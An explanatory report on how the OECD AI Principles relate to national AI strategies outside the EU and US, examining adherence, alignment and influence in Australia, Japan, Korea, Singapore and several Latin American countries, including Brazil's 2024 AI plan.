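# The OECD AI Principles in national AI strategies outside the EU and the United States

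## What the OECD AI Principles ask of a country, and what adherence means

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements on how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), and on what governments should do about it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum where 38 member governments compare policies and write common standards. Its members and six non-member countries adopted the Principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

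The OECD wants non-members to join its standards. Its 2024 report to ministers on global relations gives the aim as "to level the global playing field" and counts 1,076 cases of a non-member joining one of the 268 legal instruments then in force. The OECD's *The Secretary-General's Strategic Orientations for 2027–30* (2026) again refers to reaching beyond the current membership, and names AI as a field in which the organisation intends to lead.

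### The ten principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the legal text and has two halves. The first contains five values-based principles. Most of their duties fall on "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including the companies and public bodies that deploy one. The second contains five recommendations to governments. A government that joins undertakes to promote and implement the principles and to carry out the recommendations in its national policy.

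| Principle | One concrete duty |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue uses of AI that reduce inequalities and protect the natural environment |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Put safeguards in place, such as human oversight, that also cover misuse |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including at work |
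| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep the means to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
| 1.5 Accountability | Keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that others can analyse the outputs |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Consider long-term public investment in research, including on legal and ethical questions |
| 2.2 Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Consider promoting mechanisms, such as data trusts, for sharing data safely and legally |
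| 2.3 Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment | Review existing policy and regulation as it applies to AI, and adapt it |
| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Take steps towards a fair transition for workers, such as training and support after displacement |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Promote global technical standards that rest on consensus among many stakeholders |

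The two halves differ in how much control a government has over the outcome. It can act on 2.1 directly by spending money, but it relies on a private bank to make the bank's credit model explainable. To encourage that, it can pass a law, issue guidance, attach conditions to public contracts, or simply repeat the principle in a strategy. The Recommendation does not specify which.

The wording leaves a lot of discretion even in the five recommendations addressed only to governments, where the phrase "as appropriate" occurs five times. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, so a finance ministry that considered it and declined would still have complied. The same wording applies to data trusts and to controlled environments for testing AI systems. In the first half of the principles, people affected by an AI system should get a plain explanation of how it reached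 its output, but only "where feasible and useful". A few duties are firmer. Governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers, with no "as appropriate" attached, though they still choose the steps. None of the ten principles contains a deadline, a spending level or a required type of regulator.

The OECD had decent reasons to word the Principles flexibly. It wanted them to outlast the technology of 2019 and to be acceptable to governments with very different legal systems. But flexible wording makes it hard to say when a country has failed to do what it promised.

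### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The OECD has revised the text twice, and five of the changes bear on national policy.

The first concerns the definition of an AI system, which the OECD Council, its governing body, updated in November 2023. An AI system is now a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. The definition includes the word "content" to make clear that it covers generative AI. Definitions spread easily between jurisdictions because every AI law needs one to set its scope. According to the OECD's (2024) implementation report to its ministers, both the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the updated wording.

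The other four came with the revision of 3 May 2024. Governments should now co-operate within and across jurisdictions to promote "interoperable" governance, which in practice means national rules that differ but are compatible enough for a company to work under several of them. The safety principle now includes a duty to be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also has a clause on information integrity, which complements a new reference to misinformation and disinformation in principle 1.2. Both additions include a reminder to respect freedom of expression. Principle 1.1 now explicitly mentions environmental sustainability.

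These dates matter when comparing the Principles with a national document. The OECD had not yet written the passage on overriding AI systems in 2021, so a country whose strategy from that year doesn't mention the subject was not ignoring the OECD. The headings changed too. Until 2024 principle 1.2 was headed "Human-centred values and fairness", so a national text that uses this phrase probably drew on the 2019 version or something derived from it.

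### What a government commits itself to

OECD instruments include Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. An adherent is any government under that commitment, whether an OECD member or a non-member that has formally joined.

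The Recommendation provides for reporting on its implementation, but not for penalties or a procedure by which a citizen or another government could complain. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee, in which governments are represented, must report to the Council by May 2029, five years after the latest revision, and at least once every ten years after that. The 2024 report was the first. Its main findings describe the adherents as a group. For example, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. Much of the evidence comes from the governments themselves, through a survey that feeds the OECD.AI policy database.

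In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) argues that its non-binding standards, which include the AI Principles, achieve a high level of implementation because members adopt them by consensus and then receive toolkits and periodic reviews. The OECD is judging its own work here, and the same update also reports shortcomings. Most adherents carry out its 1979 Recommendation on environmental impact assessment, but after forty-five years some still have "important implementation gaps", including in public participation. The AI Principles are much newer and use weaker wording, so they have probably not done better everywhere.

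### Who has joined

According to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first 42 adherents were the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. By December 2023 the OECD counted 46 adherents, made up of 38 members and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

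Eight non-member adherents is a small number by OECD standards. The OECD instrument with the most non-member parties, a convention on mutual assistance in tax matters, had 87 in April 2024, and even the scheme for certifying seed in international trade had 27. Of the eight, Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania were candidates for OECD membership by 2024, and the OECD described Ukraine as a prospective member. The organisation discusses adherence to its standards as part of accession talks, as it has with Indonesia on bribery, procurement and water. So for some of these governments, adhering to the AI Principles may have had as much to do with joining the OECD as with AI.

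Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, also adhered to the Principles in June 2025. Because Principle 1.2 refers to democratic values, the country's adherence suggests that governments can interpret that principle broadly.

Published figures for the current number of adherents do not match. When the OECD (2024) announced the revised Principles in May 2024, it counted 47 adherents, "now including the EU". That matches the sum of 38 members, eight non-members and the European Union, which the OECD's report of the previous month had listed separately from the other 46. An OECD overview page still gives 47. But Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) puts the kingdom "among 10 non-OECD member states", which together with 38 members would make 48.

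The most likely explanation is that the overview page is out of date and that the newspaper's ten are the earlier eight plus the EU and Saudi Arabia. That would make 48 adherents, 47 of them countries. However, the newspaper does not name the ten, and the EU is not a state, so the newspaper's wording does not rule out that another country had also joined.

A Government of Uruguay document on transparency in AI cites the OECD AI Principles, and the OECD's policy database includes Uruguay's national AI strategy (OECD, 2025). Uruguay's national contact point, the official who reports to the OECD, entered the strategy in July 2025. Neither amounts to adherence, because a government can cite a standard without joining it and the database also includes countries that have not joined. Uruguay was not on the December 2023 list of adherents, and until the OECD names it as one, it is safer to treat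 it as a non-adherent that uses the Principles.

In the three regions where the Principles have spread most visibly beyond Europe and North America, the confirmed adherents come to fifteen:

- Asia-Pacific: Australia, Japan, Korea and New Zealand as members, Singapore as a non-member.
- Latin America: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico as members, Argentina, Brazil and Peru as non-members.
- Middle East and North Africa: Israel as a member, Egypt and Saudi Arabia as non-members.

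China, India and Indonesia are the large absences.

### Two weaker ties, and the case of India

All three of those countries do have a link to the Principles through the G20, the group of major economies. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from it. The OECD's notes to the Recommendation use the word "welcomed", though elsewhere the OECD uses the stronger word "endorsed". This gave the content of the Principles a much wider political audience, but it did not make any government an adherent. A G20 government that has gone no further has not taken on the Recommendation's expectation of best efforts.

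The other tie is membership of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), in which governments and outside experts work together on responsible AI. It began in 2020 with fifteen founding members and merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. By the OECD's count, the merged partnership had 44 member countries plus the European Union, and Malta and Saudi Arabia raised the number of countries to 46 in February 2026. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must adhere to the Recommendation, show an active role in responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year.

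The adherence rule applies to countries seeking to join GPAI as new members, so existing members are not necessarily adherents. India, a G20 country, was a founding member of GPAI in 2020, held the chair when the merger with the OECD was announced in New Delhi, and hosted a GPAI Council meeting there in February 2026. By April 2024 it had also joined 14 OECD legal instruments. But it was not among the eight non-members that had adhered to the Principles by December 2023, and the total of 47 adherents that the OECD gave in May 2024 is accounted for without it. Its GPAI membership is not evidence that it has adhered since.

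Similarly, Serbia and Senegal are members of the merged partnership but were not on the 2023 list. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered to the Recommendation but do not appear among GPAI's members.

India works within a body founded on the OECD AI Principles and has welcomed closely related principles at the G20, but on the evidence to May 2024 it has not adhered to the OECD Principles themselves. Adherence therefore cannot explain any resemblance between Indian policy and the Principles.

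### Alignment, influence and implementation

Adherence is a formal act that can be checked against a list. Little can be inferred from it about what a government then writes or does, so three further terms are useful. Each needs its own kind of evidence, though people often use them interchangeably.

Alignment is overlap in content between a national document and the Principles, whatever the cause. Anyone can establish it by comparing the two texts. Influence means that the Principles caused some of the national document's content. The evidence for influence has to be a citation, borrowed wording, or an account from the people who drafted the document. Implementation is government action that puts a principle into effect, such as money spent, a law in force or a staffed office.

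A few countries already had national AI strategies in 2017. If one of those strategies promised public money for AI research, it aligns with recommendation 2.1, but the recommendation could not have influenced it because it did not exist until 2019. If the money never arrived, the promise was not implemented either.

It is easy for a national AI strategy to align with the OECD AI Principles. The ten principles cover growth, rights, safety, research, skills and international co-operation, so a strategy that overlapped with none of them would be hard to write. Influence is harder to show, even when a document cites the principles. The Government of Uruguay's document on transparency quotes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics first and brings in the OECD AI Principles as an addition. This shows that its drafters knew the OECD text, but not whether they would have written anything different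 without it.

The OECD's 2024 report has evidence of all three kinds but does not always distinguish them. It maps national strategies onto the Principles and finds "significant commonalities", which is alignment. It notes that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the Principles for their strategies, which is influence, though self-reported. But it also treats the number of policy initiatives, about 850 from the adherents and the EU, and the ease of matching them to the Principles, as demonstrating that adherents are implementing the Principles. The number shows that governments have been active on AI, but not that the Recommendation was the reason or that the initiatives achieved much. The OECD describes mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare".

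## Influence on national frameworks: Australia, Japan, Korea and Singapore

Australia, Japan, Korea and Singapore are all adherents, and all four have national frameworks that align with the OECD AI Principles. Four tests help to show whether the Principles also influenced those frameworks:

- Citation: does the national document refer to the Principles? As with Uruguay's document on transparency, a reference shows only that the drafters knew of them.
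- Timing: did it appear after May 2019? If not, its drafters can at most have seen an OECD draft.
- Wording: does it share phrases that two groups of drafters would be unlikely to hit on separately? "Fairness" is too common to count.
- Revision: did it change when the OECD changed its text in 2023 and 2024? This is good evidence of a continuing tie, unless both were simply reacting to generative AI.

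### Australia

*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, came out less than six months after the OECD's principles. Each of its eight voluntary principles has a counterpart among the OECD's five values-based ones.

| OECD principle (2019 heading) | Australian principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Leaves out economic growth; adds future generations |
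| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Human-centred values; Fairness; the privacy half of Privacy protection and security | Splits one principle into two and a half; leaves out labour rights |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability; Contestability | Adds a timely process for challenging an outcome, where the OECD asks only for the information needed to challenge it |
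| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Reliability and safety; the security half of Privacy protection and security | Has no explicit duty to keep datasets and decisions traceable |
| 1.5 Accountability | Accountability | Brings in human oversight, which the OECD puts under 1.2; adds external review of systems that significantly affect rights |

The OECD's five recommendations to governments have no counterpart, since Australia wrote its principles for organisations that build or use AI.

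According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues AI ethics principles*, the Australian government began consultations in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text. The discussion paper for that consultation already proposed eight principles, including contestability. Australia therefore did not create the contestability principle by splitting OECD principle 1.3, even though the table makes its eight principles look like a subdivision of the OECD's five.

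Between April and November, the list lost "generates net-benefits", "do no harm" and "regulatory and legal compliance", and gained wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety. All three additions resemble headings that the OECD had published in the meantime. "Human-centred values" makes up half of an OECD heading, and both texts use the rather unusual phrase "transparency and responsible disclosure".

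Australia may also have drawn on the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019. They include a requirement called "societal and environmental well-being", which is closer to the Australian heading than anything in the OECD text. It is reasonable to conclude that the OECD AI Principles influenced part of the Australian list, and that Australia had settled much of the rest before the Principles existed.

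The principles have since become less prominent as advice to business. The department's web page, last updated in December 2025, describes their role in the past tense and states that newer guidance "evolves" them. This guidance, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), sets out six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and maintaining human control. The practices align with the eight principles, but the key international sources the centre names are an ISO standard on AI management systems and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The OECD points out that NIST based its framework partly on the OECD AI Principles, so some of their content may have reached Australian companies indirectly.

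The guidance follows the OECD's revisions on one point, the definition of an AI system, which its glossary copies word for word and credits to OECD.AI. It also advises organisations to plan how to override a system and when to decommission it, a recommendation the OECD added to its text in 2024. The centre does not credit the OECD for that advice, and an engineer could have reached it independently.

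The department's *National AI Plan* (2025) quotes the same definition. According to GovTech Review's *Australia's National AI Plan*, the government earlier proposed mandatory guardrails but now relies on existing, largely technology-neutral laws. Neither approach conflicts with the OECD AI Principles.

Government bodies still use the eight principles. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* is based on them and derives practices for public bodies from each one. A technical standard of July 2025 also reinforces them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government’s use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Department of Finance says in a statement, part of a collection published by ANU Cybernetics, that it applies the Australian principles and uses OECD definitions to work out which of its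 systems count as AI.

Adoption among companies is less consistent. The National AI Centre cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

### Japan

Japan both influenced the OECD Principles and was influenced by them. The government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, about two months before the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation. The seven principles cover human-centredness, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. They overlap heavily with the OECD's list, but Japan gives education and fair competition the same status as privacy, while the OECD covers skills and competition in its recommendations to governments.

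The OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's digital policy committee approved a draft on 14–15 March, about two weeks before Japan finished its own principles. Japan was an OECD member throughout, so each text could have influenced the other, and neither was simply derived from the other.

Japan had also helped to start the process. When it hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology in April 2016, it proposed that the G7 develop common principles for AI research and development, with help from the OECD. The OECD held its first forum on AI later that year. In 2017 a Japanese government panel published its "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions".

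The OECD's 2024 report lists Japan's research guidelines and its human-centric principles among national guidelines "largely aligned with the OECD AI Principles". Their content does align, but this is not evidence of OECD influence, because both documents predate the Recommendation.

The OECD's influence on Japan is easier to find in later Japanese work. According to the same report, Japan referred to the OECD AI Principles in discussions at its AI Strategy Council, in a tentative summary of AI issues and in draft AI guidelines for business. By then Japan was again shaping international rules. Under its presidency in May 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima Process on generative AI, whose guiding principles build on the OECD's.

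Japan's main AI statute is much more loosely connected to the OECD AI Principles. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of it took effect that June, and the rest, including the creation of an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, took effect in September. The Act requires companies to co-operate with government policy but sets no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can then give guidance. The Act also requires the government to prepare guidelines that reflect the intent of international norms. The OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima documents would both qualify.

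The wording of Japan's Act shows little sign of OECD influence. The Act defines AI as technologies that substitute for human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, while the OECD defines AI systems by their inputs and outputs, without comparing them to people. Japan kept its own definition even though it had supported the OECD's.

Japan's cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the Act in December 2025. The plan aims for wider use of AI, domestic development, trustworthiness and international co-operation, so it aligns with several OECD recommendations. But Japan was pursuing most of these aims before the OECD adopted the Principles in 2019, so the plan is weak evidence that the Principles changed Japan's aims.

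### Korea

Korea has gone furthest in turning principles into law. Its government issued national AI ethics guidelines in December 2020, nineteen months after the OECD adopted its principles. The guidelines contain three basic principles (human dignity, the common good and using technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements. Most are familiar, such as privacy, safety, transparency and accountability, but one requirement, solidarity, has no heading of its own in the OECD text.

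The structure and wording of these guidelines do not show that they came from the OECD. The evidence is Korea's own account, reported by the OECD, that it incorporated the Principles into its national AI strategy, ethical standards and implementation strategy for trustworthy AI. Korea then added a self-assessment checklist in February 2022 and more detailed guidelines, with examples for particular sectors, in April 2023. It also produced AI ethics textbooks for schools.

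Korea's AI Basic Act is binding. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In translation, its definition of an AI system is close enough to the OECD's to compare phrase by phrase.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, since November 2023 | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | AI-based system |
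| Purpose | Human-defined objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives | Given objectives |
| Operation | Makes outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Surroundings | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Real and virtual |
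| Variation | Autonomy | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Autonomy and adaptiveness |

The Korean definition has the same parts as the OECD's but mixes wording from the 2019 and 2023 editions. "Infers" and "adaptiveness" belong to the 2023 edition, while "real" and a list of outputs without "content" belong to the 2019 one. Drafters working from scratch are unlikely to have produced this mixture, so the wording test gives a clear positive result and the revision test a partial one. The omission of "content" matters less because the Act defines generative AI separately.

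The Act departs from the OECD definition in one substantive way. It describes an AI system as "AI-based" and defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. Its scope therefore depends partly on a comparison with human beings, which the OECD avoided.

The Act's duties go well beyond anything the Principles require:

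- A company must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes certain uses in health care, hiring, lending and energy. It must also label generated output.
- A company that offers high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, human supervision and documentation of its safety measures.
- Developers of the very largest models must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the government. The threshold is 10^26 operations of computing used in training, along with other criteria.
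- Large foreign providers with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative.
- The government can investigate, order a company to correct a violation, and impose fines of up to 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000.

Several of these duties, such as the duty to inform users (principle 1.3), have a basis in the OECD text. But the OECD text has no list of high-impact uses, no computing threshold and no fines. The way the law sorts AI by level of risk looks more like the European Union's AI Act. Korea's science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it starts imposing fines, so the enforcement powers had little practical force for most of 2026.

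### Singapore

Singapore's AI governance framework also predates the OECD Recommendation. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* dates the first edition to 23 January 2019, four months before the Recommendation. Singapore was involved in writing the OECD's principles too. The *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* includes an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind the national framework.

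The Model Framework is voluntary and starts from two broad principles. AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. The framework translates these principles into management decisions, such as how much human oversight a system needs. A company considers how likely a wrong decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A person should approve each decision if both are high, as with some medical diagnoses, while the system can act alone if both are low, as with product recommendations. In between, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. The framework also covers data, internal responsibility and communication with customers. The second edition, in 2020, added robustness and reproducibility, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

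AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that IMDA developed, breaks each of its eleven principles into things a company can check. For process checks, the company answers questions about how it manages a risk and supplies documents as evidence. Other checks are technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. For a loan model, the fairness test might compare how often the model wrongly rejects men and women. The toolkit then produces a report. Companies can share it with their stakeholders, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

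The AI Verify report has no general pass mark. Companies can use AI Verify to support their claims about a system, but they still decide how much unfairness is acceptable. Even so, the tool directly addresses adherents' complaint to the OECD that the values-based principles are hard to turn into practical measures.

IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* describes AI Verify's eleven principles as "consistent with" frameworks from the EU, the OECD and Singapore. One of the eleven, "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being", combines the start of an OECD heading with the EU expert group's phrase. The OECD Principles therefore probably influenced AI Verify, alongside European and Singaporean texts.

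Singapore does not seem to wait for OECD revisions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework (Generative AI)* (2024) dates the framework's proposal to January 2024, months before the OECD revised the Principles with generative AI in mind. A framework for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, followed in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records an update in May. *From dialogue to delivery* (2026), by Russo, O'Connor, Hernandez and colleagues, describes Singapore's overall approach as existing legislation plus voluntary guidance, testing and frequent updates.

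Singapore adhered at some point between May 2019 and December 2023. It already had a framework and did not need the OECD's as a template, so its reasons were probably commercial and diplomatic. As a small trading economy, it has a strong interest in compatible rules abroad, and it has signed digital agreements covering AI with Australia, Chile, Korea and New Zealand, all adherents. Adherence also fits its role in the region. According to *Strengthening global AI safety*, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guides on AI governance adapt global principles such as the OECD's.

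### Overlap with UNESCO and other texts

Shared values alone don't establish that a national framework drew on the OECD, because other organizations promote the same values. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, with the support of its 193 member states. The Recommendation's ten principles include safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. A ministry that uses these terms in a framework today could have taken them from UNESCO, the OECD or neither.

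UNESCO's text could not have influenced Australia's 2019 principles or Korea's 2020 guidelines, because it did not yet exist, but other texts could have. Anna Jobin and colleagues, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), found 84 sets of guidelines. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them. With so many texts in circulation, a match with the OECD's headings proves very little about the OECD's influence.

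Definitions are better evidence of OECD influence. UNESCO deliberately gave no single definition of AI, so it cannot be the source of the definition in Australia's plan or the phrases in Korea's Act. This shows that the OECD influenced vocabulary and legal scope, since a definition helps decide which systems a law covers. It does not show that the OECD persuaded either country to care about fairness.

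The OECD's 2024 report relies on explicit references as evidence of the Principles' influence on values. Korea named three policy documents that incorporate the Principles, and Japan named several government initiatives that refer to them. Elsewhere, Israel drew on them for a draft white paper on AI regulation, and Mexico used them in recommendations on personal data. These references count against the claim that the similarities are all coincidence, because officials in these countries knew the OECD text and chose to mention it.

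The references are weaker evidence that the Principles changed policy. They come largely from governments that had already endorsed the Principles and were reporting to the body that wrote them. The OECD sent its questionnaire to delegates in its own working party on AI, who are likely to know the Principles better than most of their colleagues at home and to think more highly of them. The report states that "most Adherents" described positive outcomes but doesn't give a number for that question. It does give numbers for two questions about advanced AI, one answered by 17 of the 46 adherents and the other by 7.

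Japan reported referring to the OECD AI Principles at bodies including the council that drew up its Social Principles. That council finished its text before the OECD adopted the Recommendation, so Japan cannot have derived the Social Principles from the finished OECD text. The reference may concern an OECD draft or the council's later discussions. Korea's claim to have drawn on the OECD Principles is stronger, because its guidelines came later and its Act contains OECD wording.

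## From commitment to action in Latin America

Australia, Japan, Korea and Singapore were working on AI governance before the OECD adopted its Principles or soon afterwards, which makes it hard to tell what adherence added. Latin America and the Caribbean offer a broader comparison because, by early 2022, seven governments in the region had adhered and many more had not. The OECD and CAF, the region's development bank, studied 17 of the region's governments in *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022).

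The work began in the summer of 2020. The researchers surveyed the agency responsible for digital government in each country, interviewed senior officials and practitioners, and researched each government's policies themselves. Every government then had two periods of several weeks to comment on the findings and send more information. This probably removed some errors, though it also gave governments a chance to soften the findings about them.

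The review covers AI in the public sector, while the OECD AI Principles also cover private companies. Chile's strategy, for instance, is mostly about industry, so a study of government use captures only part of it. The findings also describe the region in early 2022, and several of the countries have since replaced their strategies.

### Adherence without a strategy, and a strategy without adherence

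Seven of the 17 countries had a national AI strategy or were writing one, and seven had adhered to the Principles. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru were in both groups. Uruguay had a strategy but had not adhered, Costa Rica had adhered but had no strategy, and the other nine had done neither.

Six of the seven adherents had at least a draft strategy, compared with one of the ten non-adherents. Adherence probably did not cause most of this difference. A government with a capable digital agency and an interest in international standards is more likely both to adhere to the Principles and to write a strategy, even if neither leads to the other. Mexico launched its strategy in March 2018, fourteen months before the OECD adopted the Principles, so adherence could not have prompted it.

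Uruguay had not adhered to the OECD AI Principles, but OECD/CAF named it one of the region's two leaders, alongside Colombia and ahead of the other six adherents. Uruguay's digital government agency, Agesic, had written the region's only strategy devoted entirely to AI in public administration. The strategy had nine principles of its own, including transparency, respect for human rights and privacy by design.

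Costa Rica was among the first adherents in 2019, but nearly three years later it was still working on a roadmap towards a strategy. It was working with the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which had adopted the OECD AI Principles for a programme on responsible AI. All 17 governments belong to the IDB, so the Principles could influence even non-adherents through the bank, which makes them a poor control group.

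Mexico adhered to the OECD AI Principles in May 2019, when its national AI strategy was already in trouble. The 2018 strategy was the first in the region, and the government issued 14 AI principles and a risk assessment tool alongside it, both based on Canadian models. A new administration took office that December, and officials who had worked on the strategy told the reviewers that much of the country's digital government work then stopped.

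A coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups published a fuller agenda in September 2020. Mexico reported this agenda to the OECD's policy database, but OECD/CAF could not establish whether the government had adopted it as policy, and the government did not clarify when asked. Mexico remained an adherent to the Recommendation throughout, since adherence does not depend on having a working strategy.

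### Six checks on a strategy

OECD/CAF also compared the strategies on six features that make a plan easier to carry out: specific actions, measurable goals, responsible actors, time frames, funding mechanisms and a monitoring instrument. They could do this for six countries, including Peru, whose strategy was still a draft. Mexico's strategy was not publicly available.

All six strategies had objectives and specific actions. They differed on the other five checks:

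| Country | Measurable goals | Responsible actors | Time frames | Clear funding | Monitoring instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Yes | For each action | Clear periods | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | For each action | Start dates, no deadlines | No | No |
| Argentina | Yes | For each broad area | For some actions | No | No |
| Uruguay | For some actions | None noted | Generally none | No | No |
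| Brazil | One clear target | None noted | Generally none | No | No |
| Peru (draft) | Generally none | None noted | Generally none | No | No |

These are modest tests. A strategy passes the funding check if it explains where the money will come from, even if the money never arrives. Yet five of the six strategies failed it, all from governments that OECD/CAF otherwise praised for leadership or commitment. A government can publish a list of actions without much internal argument, but it needs the finance ministry's agreement to set a budget.

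Colombia was the only country to pass all six, and its planning system is a more likely explanation than the OECD Principles. It issued its strategy as a CONPES document, the format its national planning council uses for policies of every kind. These documents normally include a table of actions, responsible bodies, dates and costs. The Principles do not recommend any of these, and the other four adherents compared here did not produce them. OECD influence is possible, since Colombia was an adherent and published its strategy in November 2019, six months after the Principles.

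Uruguay was a regional leader on the review's broader assessment, but its strategy did worse on the checks than those of Argentina and Chile. The strategy document did not capture practical work that Uruguay had under way. Strategy documents are therefore an imperfect guide to what a country is doing, because they can leave out existing work or include plans that are never carried out.

### A rating that assumes its own result

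In the review, OECD/CAF also graded each country's capacity to establish legal and ethical frameworks for AI, which seems to bear directly on whether adherence to the OECD AI Principles matters. According to a note to the chart, they put every country that adhered to the Principles at "demonstrates solid commitment" or higher.

Costa Rica therefore could not score below that level, although it had neither a strategy nor AI principles of its own. The label is defensible as a description, since adhering is a commitment of a sort. But using the chart to argue that adherents have better frameworks would be circular, because the reviewers guaranteed adherents a minimum score. A fair test would grade each country's laws and guidance without knowing whether it had adhered, then compare adherents with non-adherents.

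In the survey, seven of the 11 digital government agencies that answered one question described insufficient guidance on the ethical use of data as a strong or moderate barrier to their work. The seven included agencies from countries that had adhered to the OECD AI Principles, written their own principles, or both. This evidence is indirect, because the question was about data and the reviewers used it as a stand-in for AI ethics. Still, it suggests that officials in some adherent countries did not know how to apply the principles their governments had signed up to.

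The reviewers called a commitment to ethical principles "likely to be a necessary but not necessarily sufficient condition" for trustworthy use of AI, and argued that principles need to become part of how governments make decisions. The condition requires only some set of ethical principles, which need not be the OECD's, and Uruguay had its own.

Some of the region's binding rules also came from outside the OECD process. OECD/CAF found that recent data protection laws in Barbados, Brazil, Ecuador, Jamaica, Panama and Peru were strongly aligned with the principles on fairness and transparency, though four of the six had not adhered to the OECD AI Principles. OECD/CAF compared the laws with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a more plausible model for a privacy statute than the AI Principles. It also found that such laws generally failed to say how a person could contest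 an automated decision, something the OECD principle on transparency is meant to make possible.

### Brazil's strategy and its later plan

Brazil is the best case for distinguishing the influence of the OECD AI Principles from their implementation. Its science ministry published the national strategy in April 2021, nearly two years after Brazil adhered to the principles, and stated explicitly in the introduction that the strategy was based on the OECD's five values-based principles.

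The same strategy did badly on the six checks. It had specific actions, but OECD/CAF found that it largely lacked measurable goals and generally set no time frames. They also noted no responsible actors for its actions, and it had no monitoring instrument and no clear funding mechanism. The strategy promised to develop ethical principles for Brazil, but the government had not released any by the time of the review.

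Brazil's one clear target was to use AI in at least 12 public services by 2022. This is easy to count, but it measures adoption. Brazil could have met it with 12 systems that nobody can explain or challenge, without putting principle 1.3 into effect. A target closer to the Principles would have counted, for example, the services that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or that offer a way to appeal.

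In July 2024 the government presented a much more concrete programme, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), covering 2024 to 2028. The plan budgets about R$23 billion, or roughly US$4 billion at the time, across five areas: infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation and support for regulation. One of its goals is a supercomputer that would rank among the five most powerful in the world.

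The PBIA is a clear improvement on the 2021 strategy in its specific actions, measurable goals, time frames and funding. It also aligns with the OECD's recommendations on research, infrastructure and skills. However, the R$23 billion is planned money, which the government may not spend in full. Much of it is credit, which companies must choose to take and which the state expects them to repay.

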